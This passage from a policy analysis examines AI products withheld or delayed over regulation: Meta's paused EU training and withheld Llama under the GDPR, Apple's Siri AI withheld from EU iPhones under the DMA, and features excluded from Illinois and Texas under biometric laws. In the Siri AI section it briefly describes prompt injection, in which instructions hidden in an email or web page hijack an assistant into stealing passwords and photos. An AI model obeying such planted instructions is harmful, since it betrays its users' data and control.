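The cost of waiting has probably risen since then. Willison (2026) quotes the policy writer Dean W. Ball, who argues that a company has only a short time to earn back the cost of a leading model before competitors catch up and margins shrink, so every week of delay hurts. Ball was writing about access limits imposed by the US government, but a company that withholds its own model gives up the same weeks of income. It also bears that loss alone, while its competitors, including those that never left the market, would also benefit if the rules were relaxed.

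This makes the tactic implausible for the best model a developer sells, but more plausible where withholding a product costs little. Meta gave its Llama models away, so keeping one out of the EU lost it no direct sales. Many Europeans will presumably buy an iPhone with or without Siri AI. These are also among the cases in which the companies complained most publicly about European rules.

The pattern of delays mostly suggests that companies were unsure how the law applied, rather than that they withheld models to put pressure on regulators. Delays became rarer while the GDPR stayed in force, which is hard to explain if companies were holding out for its repeal. They were more common for images, sound and video, where personal data is harder to remove. With Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic served European developers from the start and held back only the web version, which seems an unlikely way to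 apply pressure. Meta's high rate of delays fits either explanation, because the company holds an unusual amount of personal data and has also campaigned against the rules.

Declining to sign the AI Pact, a voluntary pledge of commitment to the AI Act, is weak evidence that a company is boycotting Europe. Davies notes that Apple and Meta declined to sign. Anthropic and Mistral also declined, and Mistral, a French developer, is unlikely to be boycotting Europe.

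A company can fear a law and also want it repealed, so lobbying explains why companies publicize some delays better than it explains the delays themselves.

Not every legal delay comes from uncertainty about the law. Google postponed Bard's EU launch in 2023 over specific objections from the Irish regulator. CoinGeek, citing Politico, reported that Google had given too little notice and had not shown the regulator a data protection impact assessment, which sets out the risks to people's data and how the company will reduce them. Google knew, or could easily have found out, that the regulator would want one. This delay counts as regulatory, just as one caused by a vague rule would, but Google could have avoided it by doing the paperwork earlier, and clearer law would not have prevented it.

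## European data protection law and withheld models

The GDPR regulates the processing of personal data, which is any information about an identifiable person. It has no rule about releasing AI models. A developer processes personal data when it trains a model on text and pictures about people, and often when the finished model answers questions. Each time, the developer needs a lawful basis and has to respect people's rights to object and to have data erased. It may also have to assess the risks in writing beforehand.

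### What the GDPR requires of a model

The GDPR lists six lawful bases for processing personal data. In *AI at Risk in the EU*, Arnal (2025) considers two of them, consent and legitimate interests, relevant to AI training. Nobody could get consent from everyone who appears in a scrape of the web, so developers usually rely on legitimate interests, which allow a company to process personal data without consent if its reasons are good enough.

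In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, explained how to judge those reasons. The company must have a lawful, specific and real interest, such as building a chatbot. It must need the personal data for that purpose and have no less intrusive way to achieve it. Finally, the interests of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's. That balance depends partly on whether people could reasonably expect their data to be used this way, given where they posted it and what the company told them. This balancing test is the kind of uncertain standard that Calfee and Craswell modelled.

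A company that relies on legitimate interests must let people object. This right is narrower than an ordinary opt-out, because people must give grounds relating to their own situation and the company can refuse if it has compelling reasons. A form that accepts every objection therefore goes beyond the legal minimum. This can help the company when a regulator weighs the two sides' interests, since the EDPB counts as mitigation only steps that go beyond what the law requires.

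Erasure is harder because training adjusts billions of parameters and leaves no separate record of a person that an engineer could delete. Yet models retain some of their training data. Pesch (2025), in *AI hot mess*, cites experiments in which researchers extracted personal contact details and nearly verbatim text from several models. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if the chance of extracting anyone's personal data from it, through deliberate attack or ordinary questions, is insignificant. Regulators may apply a stricter test to a model that anyone can use than to one that only employees use.

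If the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, even if the training was unlawful. If it isn't anonymous, unlawful training may make later use unlawful too, and other companies that deploy the model should check how the developer trained it. The developer then risks losing the model as well as paying a fine. This risk gives it a reason to make real improvements by filtering its training data and testing the model against extraction attacks.

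The GDPR also requires an impact assessment before any processing likely to put people at high risk. A German court held in 2025 that a company can be fined for skipping the assessment, but that the omission doesn't make the training itself unlawful. In practice, the assessment matters because a regulator has little to examine without it, as happened with Google's Bard.

### Why images, voice and video are harder

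A developer can find and replace names, telephone numbers and card numbers in text. Doing the same with faces would spoil much of the data an image model learns from, and a voice can identify the speaker even if the words don't. This probably explains much of the gap GovAI found between these models and text-only ones.

Photographs also show people who didn't post them. If an adult publishes a picture of a neighbour's child, only the adult can object through an account setting. Live video makes this worse, because camera glasses can film passers-by who have never received a notice from Meta. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that Meta wanted to use its multimodal models in such glasses, among other products.

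Pictures can also reveal a person's health, religion or politics, which the GDPR protects more strictly than other data. The EU's Court of Justice has held that information counts as health data if someone could infer a person's health from it, so a photograph of someone in a hospital bed might qualify. An ordinary portrait counts as biometric data only if a company has processed it technically in a way that makes it possible to identify the person.

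### Meta's pause and the missing Llama

In March 2024, Meta told the Irish Data Protection Commission, its lead regulator in the EU, that it planned to train its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts. From 22 May it sent Europeans more than two billion notifications and emails linking to an objection form, according to *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* (Fratta, 2024). Training was to begin on 26 June. Meta said it would exclude private messages and the accounts of under-18s, and would honour every objection. It also said it was following the example of Google and OpenAI, which had already trained on Europeans' data.

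On 6 June the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to regulators in 11 countries. Eight days later Meta paused the plan. Meta said regulators had requested the pause, and the Data Protection Commission welcomed it as Meta's own decision in *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024), though Axios wrote that regulators had "ordered" it. No authority had found a violation. Meta also said it couldn't launch its Meta AI assistant in Europe for now, because the assistant would be "a second-rate experience" without local data.

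In July Meta announced that it would not release its multimodal Llama models in the EU. Axios reported that the problem was the use of European data for training under the GDPR, not the AI Act. This explanation fits the facts poorly. Meta had stopped the planned training on European posts before it began, so those posts were not in the new model. It still intended to release a larger text-only Llama in the EU and the multimodal model in Britain, where the regulator had asked for the same pause and Meta had not yet resumed training.

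Meta may have feared that publishing an image model in the EU would prompt the same regulators to ask how the model had learned to handle faces. Or it may have withheld the model to put pressure on them. Either way, Europeans gained no protection, because Meta excluded them in the model's licence, and European companies lost the chance to build on the model. Some individuals can get around such restrictions. *Innovation Gap* (Burke, 2025) described online guides that helped Europeans reach Sora through VPNs, which disguise a user's location.

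Meta AI launched in the EU in March 2025. Meta wrote that this had "taken longer than we would have liked", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *Meta AI coming to Europe months on from DPC request*. Meta didn't start training on European posts until 27 May, so it launched the assistant without the data it had called essential in June 2024. Regulators had asked Meta to pause the training, and Meta chose to hold back the assistant as well.

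The training plan did change during the pause. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists the improvements:

- a simpler objection form that worked inside the apps and in every European country
- a longer notice period, and information on how to make all past posts private
- removal of identifying details, filtering of the training data, and filters on what the model can output
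- updated risk assessments, including the impact assessment

The working objection form matters most, because users aren't protected if their objections don't register. The filters could matter as much, but the Commission gave no figures for how well they work and asked Meta to report on this by October 2025. Other gains were small. Users had about five weeks' notice before the planned start in 2024 and about six in 2025, although anyone who noticed the first announcement had a year.

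Meta kept the core of its plan, which was to use adults' public posts unless they objected, without asking for consent. In *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025), it also added people's questions to Meta AI to the training data, which it had mentioned in 2024 only as a future possibility. The eleven-month pause therefore gave Europeans some protection, though probably less than its length suggests.

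### The German rulings of 2025

On 12 May 2025 a consumer organisation, the Verbraucherzentrale of North Rhine-Westphalia, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an interim injunction to stop Meta from starting the training, with penalties of up to €250,000 for each breach. The court refused on 23 May. Because the proceedings were urgent, Meta had to show only that its account of the facts was more likely than not.

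In the judgment, published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the court accepted that Meta needed large amounts of data and did not see synthetic data or any other alternative as a reliable substitute. It reasoned that users who posted after 26 June 2024, the date Meta had first planned to start training, should have expected their posts to be used, even though Meta had withdrawn that plan. Users could not have expected this for older posts, but the court considered the objection form enough to protect them. Meta's early announcement therefore improved its legal position a year later.

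The judges acknowledged gaps in that protection. People who appear in someone else's post can't object themselves, and schools, kindergartens and companies can't object for their accounts at all. Data can be erased from a trained model only to a limited extent. Meta told the court that it would leave such data out of future training, so that the model would gradually retain less of it.

Sensitive data was the most difficult point. In an earlier case against Meta, the Court of Justice had held that the ban on processing such data covers a whole dataset if it contains even one sensitive item that the company can't separate, unless an exception applies. Meta's dataset was certain to contain some. The Cologne judges nevertheless decided, drawing on a ruling about search engines, that where a company isn't seeking out sensitive data, the ban takes effect only once the person concerned asks for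 removal. They argued that a literal reading would make it impossible to train generative AI on mass data in the EU, and that legislators who wanted Europe to lead in AI could not have meant that. They left open whether the question should be referred to the Court of Justice in the full proceedings. If that court rejected their reading, the legality of much of the industry's training would be in doubt.

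Pesch criticises how the court reached its decision. The Irish regulator published its favourable statement the night before the hearing, and the judges gave it considerable weight although it cited no provision of the GDPR. They also relied on statements from a Meta manager that did not meet the formal requirements of German law. Pesch's account of the hearing comes from two attendees, one of them on the claimant's side. They said that Hamburg's data protection commissioner voiced serious doubts in court and announced an urgent procedure against Meta. The commissioner dropped the procedure after the judgment, for the sake of a consistent European position.

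A Dutch foundation, SOMI, applied to a second court, in Schleswig-Holstein, a month after training had started. That court dismissed the application on 12 August because the matter was not urgent enough, without deciding whether the training was lawful. Together, the two cases mean that opponents seeking an interim injunction have only the few weeks between the announcement and the start of training, when judges have no time for a full examination. A company planning a similar launch can reasonably consider the risk of a last-minute court order quite low, at least in Germany.

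### The same law in Britain

The UK had nearly the same statute, and its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), also intervened. The ICO's *Statement in response to Meta's plans to train generative AI* (2024) confirms that it asked Meta to pause those plans in June 2024. Meta announced on 13 September that it would go ahead, after simplifying its objection form and giving people longer to use it. The ICO welcomed the changes but did not approve the plan, and left Meta responsible for showing that it complied.

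| Product or plan | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Google Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 |
| Meta's training on public posts | Go-ahead in September 2024 | Began in May 2025 |
| Meta AI | October 2024 | March 2025 |
| Meta's first multimodal Llama | September 2024 | Withheld |

Arnal attributes the difference to the way the EU applies the law. One question could draw 46 opinions, from the authorities of the 27 member states, the 16 German states, and Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. This count somewhat exaggerates the problem, because a company deals mainly with one lead regulator. But the other regulators can dispute the lead regulator's decisions and have the board overrule it, as had happened repeatedly to the Irish regulator. The Irish regulator therefore had good reason to seek agreement first. It asked the board for an opinion in September 2024 and got one in December,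 but the opinion still left each regulator to apply general criteria case by case.

British users got a better objection form after three months, and EU users waited eight months longer for theirs. Some of the extra time went into more detailed safeguards and a common European position, and some was due to slow procedure. The British approach is faster because the regulator commits itself to less. A British court could still find Meta's training unlawful, so Meta accepted a legal risk in Britain that it wasn't yet willing to take in the EU.

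### Bard, ChatGPT and Grok

Europeans gained something from the delay of Google's Bard, which launched in the EU in July 2023. Before the launch, Google gave users more information and changed their privacy controls. It also promised the Irish regulator a review three months after launch.

At the end of March 2023, after ChatGPT had launched, Italy's data protection regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. It cited the lack of a lawful basis for training, inadequate privacy information and the absence of age checks. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later. By then it had published a clearer privacy notice, asked Italian users to confirm their age, and given Europeans, including those without an account, a form for objecting to the use of their data in training. These were substantial changes for a four-week suspension, and some benefited people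 well beyond Italy. However, asking users to state their age is a weak check, and OpenAI didn't have to retrain the model. In December 2024 the regulator fined the company €15 million, mainly over its earlier conduct. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed.

Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, was already available when the Irish regulator took X to court in August 2024. X had been training it on Europeans' public posts since May but gave users an opt-out setting only later. Pesch notes that many users learned of the training from another user's viral post. Within days, X agreed to stop using the European posts it had collected between 7 May and 1 August, and the case ended in September when X made that commitment permanent. Europeans gained protection for about twelve weeks of posts and kept access to Grok. It is less clear what happened to anything the model had already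 learned from those posts.

Meta informed the authorities in advance, notified its users, and was delayed by nearly a year. X began training without properly telling its users and faced court action only after three months. Pesch, a strong critic of Meta, concedes that Meta's announcement and objection form gave users more control than its rivals offered. The contrast is awkward for regulators because a company comparing the two cases could conclude that starting quietly is safer. However, Meta's announcement later helped it in court in Cologne, and a company that hides its training risks a larger fine.

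### Guidance and proposed changes in 2026

Regulators have given clearer guidance on training since 2023. In its opinion, the board accepts legitimate interests as a possible legal basis, and the French regulator added practical recommendations in 2025. The Data Protection Commission says that after talking to it, several companies added safeguards before launching in the EU. This is some evidence for GovAI's suggestion that clearer rules explain the decline in delays, though the commission is describing its own work and is not a neutral source.

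The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would confirm in statute that developers can rely on legitimate interests to process personal data for AI, provided that people have an unconditional right to object. It would also create an exception for sensitive data that remains in a training set despite efforts to avoid and remove it. Markeviciute reported that the proposal was still before the European Parliament in July 2026.

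If the proposal passes in this form, developers would no longer depend on the Cologne court's strained reading of the ban on processing sensitive data. Users would lose a strict prohibition that regulators had rarely enforced against training, but gain a firm right to the kind of opt-out that Meta offers voluntarily. People who appear in other users' photographs would still struggle to use that right, because they often don't know the photographs exist.

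Health features are a harder case for companies than general chatbots. In January 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect medical records and fitness apps to the chatbot, but excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK from the launch. The GDPR's strict protection of health data is an obvious possible reason, though this is an inference. The GDPR doesn't rule the product out, because users who choose to connect their own records can give explicit consent. Rules on medical devices might also have played a part. The UK's exclusion suggests that disagreement among EU regulators was not the main cause.

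## Competition law and Apple's withheld assistant

The GDPR applies to any company that processes Europeans' personal data, but the DMA, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, applies to only a few companies and only to some of their products. Its narrower scope makes it easier to test whether the DMA caused a delay, because one company may offer the same AI feature on a product the law covers and on another it doesn't.

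### What the DMA requires

The European Commission enforces the DMA and decides which companies are "gatekeepers". A company normally qualifies if it has an annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and runs a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The Commission then designates particular services. According to the European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A*, Apple's designated services are the App Store, the Safari browser, and iOS and iPadOS, the operating systems of the iPhone and iPad. The list doesn't include macOS, the Mac's operating system, or Siri, but the DMA applies to Siri on iPhones because Apple builds it into iOS.

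Article 6(7) requires the owner of a designated operating system to give other companies the same access to the system's features as its own services have, free of charge. According to *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a working paper from the think tank Bruegel, an assistant on a phone running Google's Android needs a way for the user to summon it, information about what the user is doing, the ability to act in other apps, and use of the system's built-in AI models. The owner may restrict access to protect the system, but only as far as is strictly necessary and proportionate.

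The duty covers only features that the gatekeeper's own services use. A gatekeeper can therefore comply by opening a feature to everyone or by withholding it from everyone, including itself.

Apple's maximum fine for a first breach would be about $42 billion, or 10% of its worldwide sales in 2025. The Commission can add penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, or about $57 million a day. The Star's *App developers urge EU action on Apple fee practices* (2025) reports that the Commission fined Apple €500 million ($588 million) in 2025 for obstructing app developers who wanted to direct users to other ways of paying. That is about 0.14% of Apple's turnover, far below the maximum. Apple's lawyers would be wrong to plan for the maximum, but an order to open up iOS could matter more to the company than another €500 million fine.

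### Two accounts of the same offer

Apple presented Siri AI on 8 June 2026. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026), Apple argued that the Commission's reading of the law would let any AI system read and send messages, make purchases, open files and act in any app without the user's continuing control. It pointed out that security researchers had already hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and photos. Such an attack typically hides instructions in an email or web page, and the assistant follows them as if the user had given them. An assistant that controls a phone could do much more damage than one that only answers questions. But the same attack can work on Apple's own assistant, so the argument depends on Apple's safeguards being better than its rivals'.

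Apple's solution was the Trusted System Agent, an intermediary through which other assistants could safely use the same capabilities as Siri AI. Apple proposed to launch Siri AI in the EU and introduce the intermediary gradually over 18 months, but the Commission refused. The Associated Press (2026) reported that Commission spokesman Regnier described the proposal as a request for an exemption of at least 18 months, and compared the Commission to a police officer who can't excuse a driver from the speed limit.

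Both sides are describing the same offer, under which Siri AI would have had access that its rivals wholly or partly lacked for up to 18 months. "Exemption" is the better legal description because the duty to give equal access starts when Apple's own product launches, but it leaves out Apple's offer to give rivals access at the end of that period.

The two sides also disagree about how much of the solution Apple had worked out. Apple said it had given regulators its plans and a technical proposal six months earlier, according to Reuters' *No tech rule exemption for Apple, EU regulators say*. Pixel Envy quotes Regnier as speaking of only "a few contacts". An unnamed Commission official told the *Financial Times* that Apple had offered little beyond the general concept, according to MacRumors' *Tim Cook Holds 'Constructive' Talks With EU Over Siri AI Launch* (2026).

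The Commission later gave its account on its questions-and-answers page, which Techopedia was quoting by about the beginning of July. There, the Commission calls the claim that the DMA stopped Apple from releasing Siri AI in the EU "incorrect" and says Apple made no concrete proposal beyond the exemption. The page is imprecise, since it describes Apple as having decided not to release Siri AI in the EU at all and doesn't mention the Mac.

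Records of the talks could show whose account is right. The day after Apple's announcement, Biehler (2026) asked the Commission, in a request titled *DMA compliance assessment of Apple's "Siri AI"*, for its correspondence with Apple, the minutes of their meetings and its internal assessments of the Trusted System Agent. The Commission extended its deadline to 22 July because several departments held the documents. It then refused the request, so outsiders still can't check what Apple proposed.

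### What the Mac shows

Apple did not withhold Siri AI from every device in the EU.

| Device | Has the Commission designated its operating system? | Apple's plan for Siri AI in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone | Yes | Withheld |
| iPad | Yes | Withheld |
| Mac | No | Available |
| Vision Pro headset | No | Available |
| Apple Watch | No | Withheld, because it needs a paired iPhone with Siri AI |

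Apart from the watch, Apple's plan follows the Commission's designations exactly, as Mayo (2026) observed in *The new Siri won't be available on iPhones in the EU* on the day of the announcement. The watch only appears to be an exception, since it depends on the phone.

Most other explanations do not account for why Apple withheld the assistant from iPhones and iPads but not from Macs. The GDPR and the AI Act apply equally to all three, and a shortage of servers or missing languages would also have affected them all. Apple was not simply holding back its most important products either, because it earns less from iPads than from Macs. The Commission had, however, designated iPadOS in 2024, even though it fell below the usual threshold for users.

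The evidence from the Vision Pro headset is weaker than that from the Mac. In *No Siri AI in visionOS 27 with a non-US Apple ID*, a post on Apple's developer forum, a user reported that owners with French accounts couldn't get the assistant. This may have been a software fault, but Apple's announcement alone doesn't prove that Europeans received the feature.

Even so, the comparison is unusually good evidence that the DMA was the cause. Without it, Siri AI would very probably have come to European and American iPhones at the same time. In this case, the evidence supports Apple's stated reason.

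Apple will withhold Siri AI from any device where the law would force it to let in rival assistants, whether it sincerely fears what they would do with users' data or mainly wants to keep rivals out or turn customers against the law. The assistant's absence from those devices therefore doesn't show that the Commission is to blame.

The Mac raises a doubt about Apple's security argument, because Mac users can already give another company's program access to most of their files and let it control other apps. Apple thus accepts on the Mac some of the risk it calls unacceptable on the iPhone. Apple could reply that the iPhone's security has always depended on keeping apps apart, and that far more people own iPhones than Macs. This is a fair point, but it supports strict permissions for rival assistants and doesn't show that Siri AI should have an 18-month head start.

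### The delay of 2024

Apple had already delayed an AI product in the EU over the DMA. Apple Intelligence, a set of features for tasks such as rewriting text and generating images, came to American iPhones in October 2024 and to European ones about five months later, in April 2025 (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*). Apple blamed regulatory uncertainty created by the DMA and warned that opening its system could weaken users' privacy and security.

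The Mac was an exception then too. Fortune (2024) noted that the release notes for a test version of macOS listed the new features as unavailable only in China, while the iPhone notes also listed Europe.

The end of the delay is harder to explain, since the DMA itself had not changed. eWeek's *Apple Delays New Siri AI for EU iPhone Users Over DMA Dispute* mentions further discussions with regulators. In March 2025 the Commission also issued two decisions on how Apple must open iOS to other companies. These may have shown Apple how strictly the Commission would read Article 6(7), although they dealt with headphones, watches and the handling of developers' requests, not AI.

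Apple may also have delayed Apple Intelligence on European iPhones because an English-only version would have been less useful in most of the EU. The update that brought it to those iPhones also added French, German, Italian and Spanish. But Apple gave European Mac users the English version in October 2024, so missing languages can't have been the whole reason for the delay.

The 2024 case suggests that a company may release a product it has withheld without winning a change in the law. However, the case is weak evidence of how long the Siri AI dispute will last. A tool that rewrites a paragraph needs little access to the rest of the phone, so Apple had less to share with competitors. Siri AI is useful largely because it can access other apps, and its rivals want the same access.

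Apple has also been late with Siri for reasons unrelated to Europe. In May 2026 it agreed to pay $250 million to settle an American class action over the assistant's delayed launch, MacRumors reports. A company can therefore face legal risk for promising a feature too early as well as for releasing it. In June, months before iOS 27 came out, Apple told Europeans that they wouldn't get Siri AI, which should make a similar claim harder to bring in the EU.

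### What the Commission asked of Google

The Commission's treatment of Google is a check on both accounts. On 27 January 2026 it opened proceedings to specify how Google must let other companies' assistants work on Android, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. Such proceedings must finish within six months. They produce binding instructions but no fine, because the Commission isn't deciding whether the company has broken the law. The Commission published draft measures in April and adopted the final ones on 16 July, five weeks after Apple's announcement.

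The final decision weakens Apple's claim that the DMA requires nearly unlimited access for any AI system. Google may screen competitors for cybersecurity and privacy risks before giving them access, according to TechCentral.ie's *EU forces Google to open up Android and its search engine*. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) explains that Google can require certification for five sensitive features, which the April draft had ruled out. Apple's complaint was therefore more reasonable in June, when only the draft existed, than in July. The decision binds only Google, but Apple has good reason to expect similar terms.

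The timetable is awkward for the Commission, which has accepted a risk on Android similar to the one an official saw in Apple's plan. Google has until July 2027, about 18 months after the proceedings opened, to finish the changes to Android, and its own assistant, Gemini, can stay on European phones in the meantime. Apple had asked for a head start of about the same length. The Commission official quoted by the *Financial Times* objected that Apple's plan could have entrenched Siri AI for two years or more before others could compete.

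Google's case differs from Apple's. Gemini was already on Android, so Google had no launch to delay, and the Commission set its deadline and the measures it must take by then. Apple wanted the delay first and, according to the Commission, hadn't explained what would follow. This difference matters legally, but it matters much less to a small company that wants its assistant to work on people's phones.

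Both sides could probably have avoided the standoff. The Commission designated iOS in September 2023, so Apple had ample warning that it would have to share whatever Siri could do. It could have built the intermediary alongside the assistant, much as Google could have prepared Bard's paperwork earlier. Regnier complained that Apple had been unable to develop access that met EU privacy and security standards. If so, no safe solution was ready in June, and by then withholding Siri AI was a lawful and fairly cautious choice.

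The Commission could have opened proceedings on Siri AI when it opened those on Android. Even if Apple's proposal was vague, the Commission could have drafted its own measures, and under the six-month limit it would have reached a decision before iOS 27 came out in September. Apple seems more responsible for the delay because only Apple could build the product, but the Commission gave Google much more specific guidance than it gave Apple.

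### Where the dispute stands

Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, and the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, discussed Siri AI by video on 30 June. Both sides called the talks "constructive", but neither gave details of any agreement (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks*). By then the Commission had received hundreds of emails from consumers who accused it of denying them the technology. Apple was also asking an EU court to rule on whether the DMA is lawful, in a case Gallagher (2025) had reported the previous October. It could therefore benefit from public anger at the law as well as from a settlement.

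When iOS 27 came out in September, iPhones in the EU did not get Siri AI. In October Apple announced that it would not sell HomeView, its new $299 smart home hub, in the EU because the assistant was still missing from iPhones there. Apple said it was "working constructively with the EU" but gave no date, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27 Features You Can't Use in the EU* (2026). Its tone was softer than in June, when it had accused regulators of refusing to engage constructively.

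HomeView also makes the dispute more expensive for Apple. Apple can still sell iPhones without Siri AI in the EU, but it gives up all sales of the hub there. This is some evidence that Apple isn't withholding Siri AI purely as a tactic, though the hub is a minor product for a company of Apple's size.

The delay will be longer than the 2024 delay if it lasts past about February 2027. While Apple keeps Siri AI off European iPhones, it has no duty to share the features that only Siri AI uses, so their owners can't get a rival assistant with the same abilities either.

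## Biometric privacy suits and features withheld from Illinois and Texas

Meta and Google have launched AI features in most of the United States but not in Illinois or Texas. Both states restrict the collection of biometric data, meaning measurements of the body that can identify someone, such as a fingerprint or a face scan. The difference between states allows a comparison like the one in Europe, where Apple offered Siri AI on one device but not another, making the DMA's effect fairly easy to see.

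### The Illinois and Texas laws

Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), or BIPA, requires a company to get a person's written consent before collecting their fingerprint, voiceprint, iris scan, or scan of face or hand geometry. The company must first explain in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data, and it may not sell or otherwise profit from the data.

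People can sue over a violation themselves. They can recover $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly, or their actual loss if that is higher, plus lawyers' fees. A court can also issue an injunction.

Potential awards used to be far larger, because the Illinois Supreme Court had held that every scan was a separate violation. A worker who clocked in and out by fingerprint 250 days a year could have claimed at least $500,000 per year. In August 2024 the state amended the Act so that a company that repeatedly collects the same data from the same person by the same method owes that person only one award. Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively* describes the amendment as overturning the Illinois Supreme Court's ruling.

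On 1 April 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, decided in *Clay v. Union Pacific* that the limit also covers suits already pending in 2024, as Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) explains. National Law Review quotes the court's reason, which was that the amendment changed only the damages and not the standards of liability. The ruling doesn't bind Illinois state courts, and it matters little for new AI products because the limit already applied to them.

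Even with the limit of one award per person, a company may owe the same person several payments, because the amendment limits awards for collecting and disclosing data but not for breaching the Act's other duties. Claimants now suing Meta seek separate damages under five subsections, which would total between $5,000 and $25,000 per person. In the earlier example of a feature that earns $10 per user, damages of $25,000 per user would make the launch unprofitable once the chance of losing passed 0.04%.

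Texas also requires companies to inform people and get their consent. Only the attorney general can sue there, for up to $25,000 per violation, yet Texas has won the larger settlements. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay Illinois users $650 million over software that suggested whom to tag in photos, and a court gave final approval in February 2021. Meta settled Illinois claims about Instagram for $68.5 million in 2023 and paid Texas $1.4 billion in 2024, according to Loevy & Loevy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened the current suit against Meta.

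Google settled an Illinois lawsuit over Google Photos in 2022 and agreed in 2025 to pay Texas $1.4 billion over its collection of user data, according to Engadget's *Google's Ask Photos feature isn't available in Texas and Illinois*. Engadget puts the Illinois settlement at $200 million, though most reports at the time put it at $100 million.

A company that settles can pay much less than the statute provides. NBC Chicago reported that Facebook users in Illinois who filed a claim in time received $397 each. Facebook denied breaking any law.

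### Four withheld features

In May 2022 Meta switched off its augmented-reality effects, which place masks and other images over a user's face, in Illinois and Texas. Meta told Axios that the effects didn't identify anyone and that neither state's law covered them, but that it wanted to prevent "meritless and distracting litigation" (Axios' *Meta to disable AR filters in Texas, Illinois*). Meta was unusually direct in giving the prospect of lawsuits, rather than the laws themselves, as its reason. It had an interest in describing such suits as meritless, since the Texas attorney general had sued it over face recognition earlier that year. Meta planned to restore the effects once it had built a screen that explained them and asked users to opt in.

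In 2023 Meta released a demonstration of Audiobox, a model that can copy a user's voice from about a sentence of speech. Meta stated in a disclaimer that the demonstration was not open to people in Illinois or Texas. VentureBeat linked the restriction to those states' laws, but Meta gave no reason in the disclaimer, so the legal cause is an inference.

Google's reason for withholding Ask Photos from Illinois and Texas also has to be inferred. The feature lets people search their photo library with questions, such as which cities they visited last year. In 2025 Google confirmed to Engadget that the feature was unavailable in the two states but didn't say why. Biometric law is the most likely explanation, because Ask Photos requires face grouping, a setting that uses facial recognition to collect pictures of the same person, and Google had settled privacy suits in both states.

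Meta's voice translation for Reels, its short videos, dubs speakers into another language using a copy of their voice. The law firm Loevy & Loevy says Meta excluded Illinois and Texas at launch and was still excluding them in May 2026. The firm alleges that Meta's own communications gave biometric and voice-rights rules as the reason, but it doesn't quote any of those communications, so this reason too is best treated as inferred.

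| Feature | Whose face or voice it processes | Evidence that law was the cause | Last confirmed status in the two states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's augmented-reality effects | The user's | Stated | Off in May 2022, with a return planned |
| Audiobox demonstration | The user's | Inferred | Closed to residents in 2023 |
| Google's Ask Photos | Everyone's in the user's photographs | Inferred | Unavailable in 2025, while Google looked for ways to extend it |
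| Reels voice translation | The speaker's in the video | Inferred | Unavailable in May 2026, according to the claimants |

Only the Reels exclusion has confirmation from 2026, and that comes from Meta's opponents in court.

A consent screen could solve the problem for the augmented-reality effects, where the only face belongs to the person using them. It wouldn't work for Ask Photos, because BIPA requires a release from each person whose face the software scans, and a photographer can't sign for everyone at a wedding. It would only partly work for voice translation, since a creator could consent for their own voice but not for a guest's. Companies would therefore probably ask for consent where the user is the only person involved, and withdraw features that also process other people's data.

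### Why these cases are good evidence

Illinois and neighbouring Indiana differ in state law but in very little else that could delay a launch. The company, product, language and federal law are the same, and a chip shortage would affect both states. A company might withhold a feature to put pressure on state legislators, but then it would presumably publicise the reason, and Google wouldn't give one.

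The exclusions seem to follow enforcement more closely than the wording of statutes. Texas's law was more than a decade old when Meta switched off the effects there, a few months after the attorney general sued. Washington State also had a biometric law without a private right of action, as NBC Chicago noted, but Meta didn't exclude it. Washington's law is narrower, so the comparison is imperfect. But Texas shows that companies will withhold features from a state where individuals can't sue if its officials have been willing to.

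These cases can't show how much private suits add to that effect, because the companies withheld the features from both states. They also don't show what Meta or Google would do if a law like BIPA applied nationwide. Only about one in eight Americans lives in Illinois or Texas, and a company loses much less by giving up those users than by giving up the whole country.

### Marin v. Meta

In May 2026, the law firm Loevy & Loevy filed nine class actions in federal court in Chicago for a group of journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators. The plaintiffs accuse Meta, Google, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and four other companies of using their voices to train AI without permission (Meisel (2026), in *Tech giants sued over ‘stealing’ voices of well-known journalists, voice actors*). Carol Marin, a retired Chicago television journalist, is the first of seven plaintiffs in the suit against Meta.

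The claimants allege that Meta trained four speech models, including Voicebox and Audiobox, on hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings by millions of people. They say that Meta used their own recordings without telling them or asking for a release. A model has to learn what makes each voice distinctive in order to imitate it, and Voicebox needs only two seconds of someone's speech to imitate their voice. The claimants argue that the models' parameters therefore contain their voiceprints.

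They have no direct proof that Meta used their recordings. They infer it because their work resembles the audio that Meta's research papers describe, and they say only Meta knows exactly where its data came from.

Meta's exclusion of Illinois and Texas from voice translation is central to the plaintiffs' case. They call it an admission that Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act covers Meta's voice products. They also argue that it proves Meta can identify and exclude people and material from Illinois. They say Meta withheld the finished feature from Illinois users to avoid being sued over it, but still used Illinois recordings to train the models behind it.

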